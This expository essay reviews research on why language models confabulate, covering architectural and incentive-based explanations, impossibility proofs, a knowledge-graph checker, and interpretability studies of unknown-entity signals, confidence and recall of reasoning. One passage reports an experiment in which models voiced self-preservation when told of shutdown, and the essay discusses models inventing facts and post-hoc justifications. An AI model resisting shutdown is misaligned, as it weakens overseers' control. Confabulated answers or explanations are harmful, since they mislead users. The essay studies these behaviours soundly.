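Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt that claims Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle, Galileo, philosophy and astronomy often appear together in text, so a model may write a fluent account of the influence, even though Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo's birth. The same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked. They conclude that chronology constrains the output only when the prompt draws attention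 to it. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but expect similar ones to appear elsewhere.

In *Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov reply directly to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. Their case rests on four premises about transformers:

- The objective is coherence rather than truth.
- The representations come from text rather than from the world.
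- The model must always generate a continuation unless something external stops it.
- The model has no principle of falsification, meaning no internal concept of a contradiction or of what would make a statement true.

Ackermann and Emanuilov infer from these premises that a transformer cannot detect its own ignorance. A person who has never come across Kalai's birthday can notice that they don't know it. In a transformer, they argue, a missing fact and a rare pattern both produce a weak signal, and nothing marks the missing fact as missing. Training can make "I don't know" more likely after prompts that resemble earlier refusals, but the model will still invent an answer when an unanswerable question looks different. They accept that incentives may reduce the number of guesses but deny that incentives can remove the cause.

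### Coherence and text

The premise about coherence concerns the training objective, which is not part of the architecture. Developers choose the objective and can train the same network either to predict text or to earn points for correct answers. In their September paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov name four mechanisms that push a model towards coherence: autoregression (generating each token from the ones before it), attention, the training objective, and fine-tuning that rewards polished answers and penalises refusals. The last is close to what Kalai and colleagues blame. Ackermann and Emanuilov also suggest research on objectives that reward a model for withholding an answer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that changing incentives cannot address the cause.

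Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the training text, which is not quite the same as coherence. "Einstein was born on 14 March" and "Einstein was born on 15 March" are equally coherent, but a model that prefers the second predicts the training text worse, because most texts give the first. Pretraining therefore favours true statements about facts that many texts repeat correctly, but it helps little with the rare facts that the singleton theorem covers.

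Learning only from text is also a property of the training data rather than the architecture, since transformers can process images too. It is unclear how contact with the world would help a model give a stranger's birthday, which people also normally learn from words. One of Ackermann and Emanuilov's own cases fits the premise badly. Their prompt placed a flashlight in a drawer and its batteries on a shelf, and asked where the flashlight was. GPT-4 put it on the shelf next to the batteries. The prompt contained the correct answer, so the model did not need any experience of flashlights to find it.

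There is some evidence that training data shape a model's representations more than its architecture does. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) examined Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a state space model, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It found virtually identical structure in 99.98% of their mid-layer representations and attributed this to the statistics of the training data. The finding fits Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that these representations reflect patterns in text, but it gives them less reason to blame the transformer. However, the study did not count the models' false answers.

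### Having to continue

A transformer must choose another token at every step, but those tokens can form the answer "I don't know". In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models generally gave this answer more often when the question stated a higher penalty for errors.

Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection by describing abstention as one more token sequence, which the model reproduces when the context triggers the right pattern. This is accurate, but a model produces "Paris" in the same way when asked for the capital of France, and nobody concludes that it can't answer the question. Their reply also weakens the premise from a claim about what a transformer can output to a claim about whether it abstains at the right time.

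The poor scores at high penalties show that current models often get the timing wrong. Experiments on the models' internal activations are needed to tell whether the network lacks the information for better timing or has it but doesn't use it.

### The missing check

No component of a transformer is designed to compare a claim with the world. This makes the fourth premise attractive, especially alongside Hirstein's view that most human confabulation requires a failure of checking as well as a failure of memory. On that view, a transformer would lack the checking process from the start.

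But a network can perform a check that nobody built into it. The consistency check that removed many of GPT-5's errors used only extra calls to the same model. Ackermann and Emanuilov could object that people designed the procedure and decided that the model should abstain when its answers conflicted. But the transformer itself judged that the answers conflicted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no concept of contradiction. The check still misses any error that the model makes twice.

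### Evidence from prompts

The September paper by Ackermann and Emanuilov illustrates the theory with seven GPT-4 outputs, each paired with a different concept from Heidegger. In one, GPT-4 credited Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950, sixteen years after her death. In another, a man who forgot his umbrella reached for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast. These are clear failures, but individual outputs do not show how common such failures are, and a poorly trained model of any design could produce them.

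The paper also reports an experiment in which twelve models each received a statement about being shut down, in three versions with ten trials per version. Adding a fictional history of reasoning before the statement increased language about self-preservation in ten of the twelve. Adding a reminder that the model has no self or goals reduced it in most of them. Ackermann and Emanuilov interpret the increase as pressure to stay coherent with a longer context.

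That is a reasonable explanation of the effect, but all twelve models were transformers, so the experiment cannot show that a different architecture would behave differently. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that fine-tuning and safety filters may account for some of the differences between models, and they recommend tests on base models. Such tests would remove the influence of post-training but would not separate the effects of the architecture from those of pretraining.

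### A proof about every computer program

A third paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), supports the architectural view by citing a mathematical proof from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). For a time, this proof was the best-known argument that hallucination could not be eliminated. It is valid, but it is not specific to transformers.

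Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function from input strings to output strings. A second function, f, gives the single correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

Now list all the models in some set, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the truth so that

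f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i

If h₀ answers "yes" to s₀, the correct answer is something other than "yes". The same rule applies to h₁ and s₁, and to each later pair, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. This technique is called diagonalisation, and Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

If f(sᵢ) is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs. For example, h₅ is wrong on s₅, s₆ and every later input. The proof also works for a list that contains only one model, so no computable model can be right under every possible f.

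The proof does not use attention, tokens or gradient descent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, lists transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models among the systems it covers. A program with hand-written rules would fail in the same way. Because the result applies equally to every alternative, it does not show that transformers are the wrong design.

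The construction is also only loosely connected to actual confabulation. It starts with the models' outputs and then picks a truth that contradicts them, whereas a fact such as Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on what any model outputs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the idea with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. No system can comply with such a request, but a model that says so has not misled anyone.

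Xu and colleagues claim that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong for some possible set of correct answers, though they exempt a model that never answers. They also acknowledge that their theory does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a birthday is well within those abilities.

An infinite number of errors also does not imply frequent errors. A model that fails only on questions longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many questions, but no user will ever type one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. This is compatible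 with the theorem by Xu and colleagues, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability.

This isn't a practical guarantee either, because the theorem assumes nothing about patterns in the truth. A learner may therefore need to see an enormous number of questions with their answers. There are more than 10⁷¹ possible 50-character strings of letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues do establish that the frequent errors of real models need another explanation, such as the data or the learning algorithm.

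Xu and colleagues also discuss more concrete limits. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is already over a million for n = 20. A model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail at this task once n is large enough. However, a model that reaches such a limit can still decline to answer.

### Concepts a model cannot represent

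A stronger argument for the architectural view would prove that no setting of the weights can solve a particular task. Kalai and colleagues themselves make arguments of this kind. They write that a specific architecture can add errors to those that come from fitting the training distribution, and they derive a minimum for these added errors from the validity test behind their main theorem.

Let G be the set of all classifiers that a given type of model can produce, with any weights and any threshold. Let opt(G) be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the test. Then

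err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − |V|/|E| − δ

with the last two terms defined as in Theorem 2. If even the best possible weights leave opt(G) large, a calibrated model must make many errors, however much data it has seen.

For multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the calibration term. With C choices per question, Theorem 4 states that

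err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies its theorem to trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. The opening "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it must give "her" the same probability, q, in both cases. Its error rate is 1 − q on the first opening and q on the second, which averages one half for every value of q. The theorem gives the same figure, since C is 2 and opt(G) is one half.

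The only way to make this model finish both sentences correctly is to change its architecture so that its context includes the pronoun. More data or a better grading scheme would not help. Theorem 4 also applies to models that are no longer calibrated, so post-training cannot avoid this limit by making δ large. But the theorem assumes that the model has to answer. If "I don't know" were a valid ending, the trigram model could use it for both sentences and make no errors, so even a proven limit of the architecture forces errors only when the model cannot abstain.

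Letter counting is the closest modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably. In its reasoning trace, R1 spells out the word, goes through it letter by letter and counts one D. The spelling they quote leaves out an E, which doesn't affect the count of Ds but would affect a count of Es.

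DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, so they share a transformer design. Tokenisation made the task harder, and training a model to write out intermediate steps largely overcame the difficulty. A transformer could also read single characters instead, but its sequences would be much longer. The example supports a modest architectural view, in which design choices make some errors more likely. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), takes a similar position and treats architecture as one of six stages of development that contribute to the problem. Ackermann and Emanuilov need a much stronger result, a proof that no weights would let a transformer recognise a missing fact, and they do not offer one.

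### The Licensing Oracle

If a transformer can't check its own claims, another program could check them. Ackermann and Emanuilov built such a program, the Licensing Oracle. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Colorado River, flows through, Utah).

The system first retrieves the part of the graph relevant to a question, and the language model writes an answer from it. Another program then extracts the claims in the answer as triples. The oracle looks up each triple in the graph and tests it against rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the system returns "I don't know".

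Ackermann and Emanuilov tested the oracle on questions about rivers in the United States. They collected data on 9,538 rivers from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and generated 17,726 questions with answers. The graph held 118,047 triples. They compared the oracle with unaided models, with two fine-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma model, and with ordinary retrieval, which adds relevant passages to the prompt but does not check the answer.

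| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The oracle gave no more correct answers than ordinary retrieval. Its advantage was that it gave no false answers to questions the graph could not support, and all its abstentions counted as appropriate. A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, gave almost the same results.

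The perfect scores follow largely from how Ackermann and Emanuilov define them. They count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, which is the same rule the oracle uses to decide when to abstain. Abstaining on a true claim missing from the graph would therefore count as appropriate, and a false claim that matches an error in the graph would pass the check. This matters because a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. The evaluation also assumes that the extraction step never misreads a claim. On a separate measure, the oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke its logical rules.

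The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker still. Ackermann and Emanuilov trained Gemma on the entire set of questions, and its accuracy fell to 8.5%. They put random guessing at 20%, so a fault in the training or scoring seems more likely than a limit of the architecture. When they trained the model to abstain, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. They treat this as evidence that fine-tuning cannot teach a model where its knowledge ends, but it comes from a single run with one small model. They also tested the systems on different numbers of questions, and tested ordinary retrieval on more questions than the dataset reportedly contains.

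An external check can still be very useful. A company that answers questions from a complete, well-maintained catalogue might reasonably prefer a system that declines whenever the catalogue has no entry. But the oracle's success would not show why the model makes errors, since a database can block a false date whether the architecture or the training produced it. The oracle can also check only what its database covers. Ackermann and Emanuilov list incomplete graphs, facts that change over time, ambiguous names and conclusions that combine several facts as limitations. The method has no obvious use for confabulated explanations, because no knowledge graph records why a model gave a particular answer.

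### Comparisons across architectures

A more direct test would be to train two architectures on the same data and compare how often they invent facts. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) comes closest. It compares attention models with Mamba models, matching the two groups on training data, tokenisers and size. Mamba models replace attention with a state-space layer, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token.

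The state-space models, which lack attention, failed as often as the attention models when they had to recall facts from memory. When a 31-line text contained a planted false statement, the attention models almost never kept to the true answer, while the state-space models often did, even when the comparison included only facts that both models knew.

Inventing a birthday is a failure of recall, so this result is evidence against attention as the cause. The architecture may well matter for the Aristotle prompt, which contains a false statement. But state-space models are generally worse at retrieving information from a prompt, so the false statement may have affected them less partly because they retrieved it less reliably. The study controls for this, but for the largest models the control relies on only eight facts.

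State-space models still generate text from left to right, so studying them can't show whether having to continue a sequence causes confabulation. Diffusion language models allow a partial test because they begin with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which describes itself as the first controlled study of hallucination in these models, reports failure modes that differ from those of ordinary transformers. Models evidently still confabulate when they don't have to generate text from left to right.

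Generating text by diffusion instead of left to right may make confabulation worse. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe images. Dimple, a diffusion model, had the same training data as the left-to-right model LLaVA-Next but invented objects substantially more often, at a rate of 19.6%. The study suggests that diffusion training is partly responsible. But Dream-VL, another diffusion model, had a rate of only 11.7%, so the method of generation can't be the whole explanation.

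Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, controlled the conditions more tightly by training both types of model on the same 50 million tokens, for the same number of steps and on the same hardware. The training text was simple children's stories, and the experiment measured speed, learning and variety rather than factual accuracy. The diffusion model wrote more varied stories with occasional grammatical errors.

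None of these comparisons shows whether the architecture or the training causes confabulation. They also leave out models with a separate memory and the reasons that models give for their answers. A decisive experiment would give several architectures the same pretraining and the same reward for abstaining, then compare their false answers on questions that their training data did not cover. If only the transformers kept giving false answers instead of abstaining, Ackermann and Emanuilov would have the evidence they now lack.

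## Whether models hold an internal signal of what they do not know

Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that nothing inside a transformer marks a missing fact as missing. Researchers can test this claim because they can read a model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and change them while the model runs. If the activations differ between questions a model can answer and questions it can't, and this difference affects whether it abstains, then the architecture does not prevent abstention. Confabulation would then result from how the network uses the signal, which depends on training. If the activations don't differ, Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection holds.

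A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that the activations contain some information. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### The "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers a question. They replaced its feed-forward networks with a more interpretable substitute built from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. They mapped which features strengthen or weaken others, then checked the map by changing features in the original model.

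One test used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given only the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. When asked in the normal chat format which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. The same weights produced both responses, so whether a model guesses or abstains can depend on the form of the prompt.

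In rough outline, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the output towards an apology whatever the question is. The name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball". This mechanism avoids part of Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection, because a missing fact doesn't need its own marker if the model declines by default and recognition turns the refusal off.

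When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these features suppressed the refusal even though Haiku did not have a correct title. Weakening the features enough made Haiku decline, and activating them on the Batson question made it invent an answer. The same failure could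 explain why chatbots invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers.

Strengthening the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The circuit is good evidence that such a mechanism exists in one model, but it may not account for most of that model's refusals.

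### Entity recognition before chat training

Anthropic had already trained Haiku to decline some questions. Finding the signal in a base model would be stronger evidence, because pretraining does not reward abstention. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

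They read the activations with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active it is (usually zero), and b is a constant vector. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did. They picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

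Google had trained these autoencoders on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a multiple of one direction to its activations, a technique called steering:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and editing the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction reduced them much more. Without steering, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added.

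Chat training therefore seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. This is good evidence that training determines whether a model abstains. The steering was very strong, though, with an added vector about twice as long as the original activation. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. Some parts of the attention layers copy a person's or film's attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, and these parts attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the name was known. But when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only slightly.

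### Directions for confabulation

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, built a dataset to study invented answers more directly. It has 1,510 prompts in eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Each category mixes real entities with invented ones. The researchers created the invented entities with the help of chatbots and used a search engine to check that they didn't exist. Llama 3 8B often answered questions about them. It defined the non-word "Brindish" as a rustic or rough-looking person and described "Chlorokinase" as an enzyme in photosynthesis.

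Ardoin and colleagues extracted a direction from the model's activations in layer 14 of 32, recorded just before it generated its first token. They compressed these activation vectors with sparse principal component analysis, which finds a few main patterns of variation that each involve only some of a vector's entries. They then averaged the compressed vectors separately for real and invented entities and converted the difference between the averages back into a direction in the original space.

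A classifier trained on the compressed celebrity prompts sorted prompts from the other categories with 95.8% accuracy, but one trained on medical prompts reached only 51.2%, which is close to chance. The celebrity classifier sorted 91.5% of the medical questions correctly, so the signal was present in them, and the extraction method probably failed to isolate it.

The classifier might have learned only to spot odd-looking names. To check this, Ardoin and colleagues trained it on the same celebrity names in questions that require no knowledge of the person, such as asking for the last letter of the name. Its accuracy on the original kinds of question fell to 50.3%. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested the same possibility in a Polish language model by comparing known entities with real but unknown ones. The familiarity signal still separated them almost perfectly, with scores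 of 0.97 to 1.00.

Steering with the celebrity direction also changed how often Llama confabulated in the other categories. Llama listed headaches, facial pain and numbness when asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented condition, but when steered away from confabulation it replied that no such disorder exists. Moderate steering left answers about real entities largely unaffected. At the extremes, Llama failed to recall real entities, and strong steering made some outputs incoherent.

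Saying that a disorder does not exist is a stronger claim than "I don't know". If Llama gave the same reply about a real disease too rare for it to have learned, the reply would be false. The experiment cannot measure this risk because all its unknown entities are invented, and the grading counts both denials and admissions of ignorance as successes. Even without steering, Llama sometimes combined a correction with an invented claim. When asked about "The Song of Seraphim" by the made-up composer Ansel Roemer, it denied that Roemer wrote the piece, credited it to Charles Gounod and dated it to 1868.

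Ardoin and colleagues also tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. The signal was harder to isolate, and only the protein prompts gave a direction that worked well across categories, with 82% accuracy. Steering with that direction still changed how often the model confabulated. The signal, like failures of recall, is therefore not unique to transformers.

### A judgement stored after the answer

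The signals described so far arise before the model answers. A model might also assess an answer it has already given. When a user asks how confident it is, it could work out a rating at that moment or retrieve an assessment it made earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both possibilities, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B.

The prompt contained the question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. Information in a transformer only flows forward, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request. If those activations determine the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before reaching the request.

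Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. This worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon, where the model outputs its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues then took the line-break activation from a question on which the model had low confidence and inserted it into a question on which it had high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

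They also blocked attention between specific positions, using a shorter prompt. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the first token of the rating in up to 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment through attention instead of reassessing the answer. The effect is modest, which suggests there are other routes, and Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored assessment as the main mechanism but not the only one.

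This assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities, which depend partly on wording. A model might be sure of a city but divide its probability between "New York" and "New York City". Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect stated confidence, which also suggests that the model evaluates the answer separately from generating it.

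The stored assessment is a richer signal that helps explain the confidence Gemma states, but this stated confidence predicted whether answers were right slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Their AUROC scores were 0.71 and 0.75 respectively. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

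The confidence rating depends on a state that existed before the request, as genuine recall requires. However, recalling a level of confidence is much simpler than reporting an injected concept or an earlier line of reasoning.

### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined whether models use such signals when they decide to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and measured the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain and fitted this formula:

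P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D)

C is the model's confidence when it could not abstain, D measures how hard the question is, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero, which gives an implicit confidence threshold of

C* = −(β₀ + β₂D)/β₁

This is a measured counterpart of the threshold t that Kalai and colleagues want included in test questions. Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as other possible factors, such as the question's topic and wording.

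Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma's activations on 500 questions. Gemma abstained less when they increased its confidence and more when they decreased it, which supports the idea that it uses its confidence signal. However, they built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction already contained some tendency to abstain. A direction derived only from whether answers were correct would have made the test stricter.

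A model can abstain too rarely because it is overconfident or because its confidence threshold for answering is too low. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Its abstention rate alone doesn't show which problem it had. Grading that penalizes abstention less could change the threshold, but it would not necessarily make the confidence signal more accurate.

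### Familiar names and missing facts

The Karpathy error shows that recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about the person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference on 12,293 factual questions. In its example, a model associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which leads to the right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born.

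One test for whether an error is driven by an association with the subject blocks attention from the subject's name and measures how much the model's output changes. If the output changes more than it does on average for correct answers, the error is classed as association-driven. By this test, Llama 3 8B made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others.

Detectors based on internal signals had AUROC values of only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by association, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. After the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rate was 33% for errors driven by association and 82% for the others. Errors driven by association made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about.

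This is the best evidence here for a weaker version of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim, namely that current models often fail to distinguish a missing fact from a strong but misleading association. Cheang and colleagues studied two existing models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, so their results don't rule out that a model trained differently could distinguish these cases. Some of the internal similarity between these errors and correct answers is also inevitable, because their classification selects errors that depend on attention to the name. But they found the same similarity when they altered other parts of the computation, which makes the result more convincing.

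*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains that a model's activations must at some point encode whether it will refuse, because the model itself makes that decision, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. In the paper's experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone, and among obscure questions they made them slightly worse.

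The signal can also become outdated. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to seven models in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer.

### Information the model does not use

Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether Gemma's answer was correct from activations at several positions where steering had no effect on its stated confidence.

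*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between detection and behaviour in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Steering the model with the difference between the average activations for the two groups made it fabricate more. Steering with a direction based on the first words of cautious and confident replies reduced fabrication to about 40%.

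When Galeone's group amplified an unknown-entity feature by up to 50 times, refusals did not increase either. Ferrando and colleagues did get near-total refusal in the same model, but they intervened differently. They added a very large vector at the name and the end of the question, using features that were most distinct in the middle layers. Galeone's group amplified a different feature in layer 22 of 26, which may have been too late to affect the decision.

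Galeone and colleagues partly connected detection with refusal by rotating their detection direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusal. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those about invented but plausible-sounding facts, while wrongly refusing 1.8% of questions about real things. The network therefore had much of the information needed to abstain but did not reliably use it, a failure that training could plausibly correct.

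### Transfer between datasets and models

Many detectors work only on data similar to their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed much worse on a new dataset, even when it was a similar question-answering task. *PARALLAX* (2026) retested several published methods and found that five performed close to chance on every dataset. Two others averaged an AUROC of about 0.88 across twelve models on one benchmark, but no method did better than chance on legal texts.

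Results are mixed on whether probes transfer between models. According to *HACK* (2025), different models fail on different questions, and a probe detects a model's errors better when it is trained on data from that model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected invented entities in text from other models. Such transfer is useful for checking answers, but it weakens the case that these probes detect a model's internal signal of what it does not know. If a probe works equally well on another model's text, it may be measuring how plausible the text is, which an outside reader could also judge.

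## Whether a model can recall its earlier reasoning

Gemma's confidence ratings drew on a stored assessment, but a user who asks a chatbot "why did you say that?" wants to know how it reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether the model stores anything that could support a true account of that process.

### The argument that a chatbot only rereads

Sceptics point out that a chatbot receives its earlier answer only as text. To explain that answer, it has to read it much as a stranger would and work out what could have led to it. It learned from human writing how people justify themselves, so it produces a justification a person might give, which matches the real cause only by coincidence. Training does little to help, because a grader who can't see the real cause can only reward an explanation for sounding right. Some sceptics would prefer chatbots to reply "I don't remember how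 I decided that".

One reply is that the model's computation is deterministic except for the random choice of each token, so processing the same conversation again rebuilds the same internal state, which later answers can draw on. Sceptics on internet forums object that position information will differ the second time, that the model will read its earlier words in light of what followed, and that too few layers remain to replay the original computation. The earlier answer used the full depth of the network, but a replay would have to finish early enough to leave some layers for putting the result into words.

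The first two objections are wrong about the transformers described so far. An earlier token keeps its place in the sequence, and information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so later tokens cannot change its vectors. The third objection is partly right.

### What later tokens can read

Each layer adds its result to the vector at a position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out how the contents of the key-value cache follow from it. If h is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the layer stores the key k and the value v:

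k = R · W_K · norm(h)

v = W_V · norm(h)

Here norm rescales the vector, W_K and W_V are matrices of trained weights, and R is a rotation that depends only on the position. Later tokens can read the internal state at an earlier position only through these keys and values.

In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the vector h has 2,560 numbers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. No single layer passes on the whole vector, and attention then blends the values from many positions into weighted sums. But the model's 34 layers together store about 70,000 numbers for every token.

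The depth problem arises because each layer reads only the keys and values of that same layer. In a network with 64 layers, layer 20 can read the vectors that entered layer 20 at earlier tokens, which leaves 44 layers to process the result. Only layer 60 can read the vectors that entered layer 60, which leaves four. The last layer's output never enters the cache, so it affects later tokens only through the sampled token.

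The sceptics are therefore right that a later pass has no room to rerun the whole computation and then describe it, but the model doesn't need to if it can look up the intermediate results, as Gemma apparently did with its confidence. Results that form in the lower and middle layers should be easier to report than those near the top. Writing a longer explanation helps less than one might expect, because every new token starts again at the first layer. The lower layers can get what an earlier pass found near the top only from the words already written.

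Some choices have no reason that a model could recall. DeepSeek-V3 may have given Kalai's birthday as 3 July rather than 15 June because of random sampling, which happens outside the network. If so, the only accurate explanation would have been that it guessed.

### When rereading and remembering coincide

The keys and values depend on h and the weights, and h depends only on the weights and the text up to that point, so identical text gives identical keys and values. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs matched exactly. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a forum post about their own experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues also say that a recomputed cache is no different from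 a stored one for the model.

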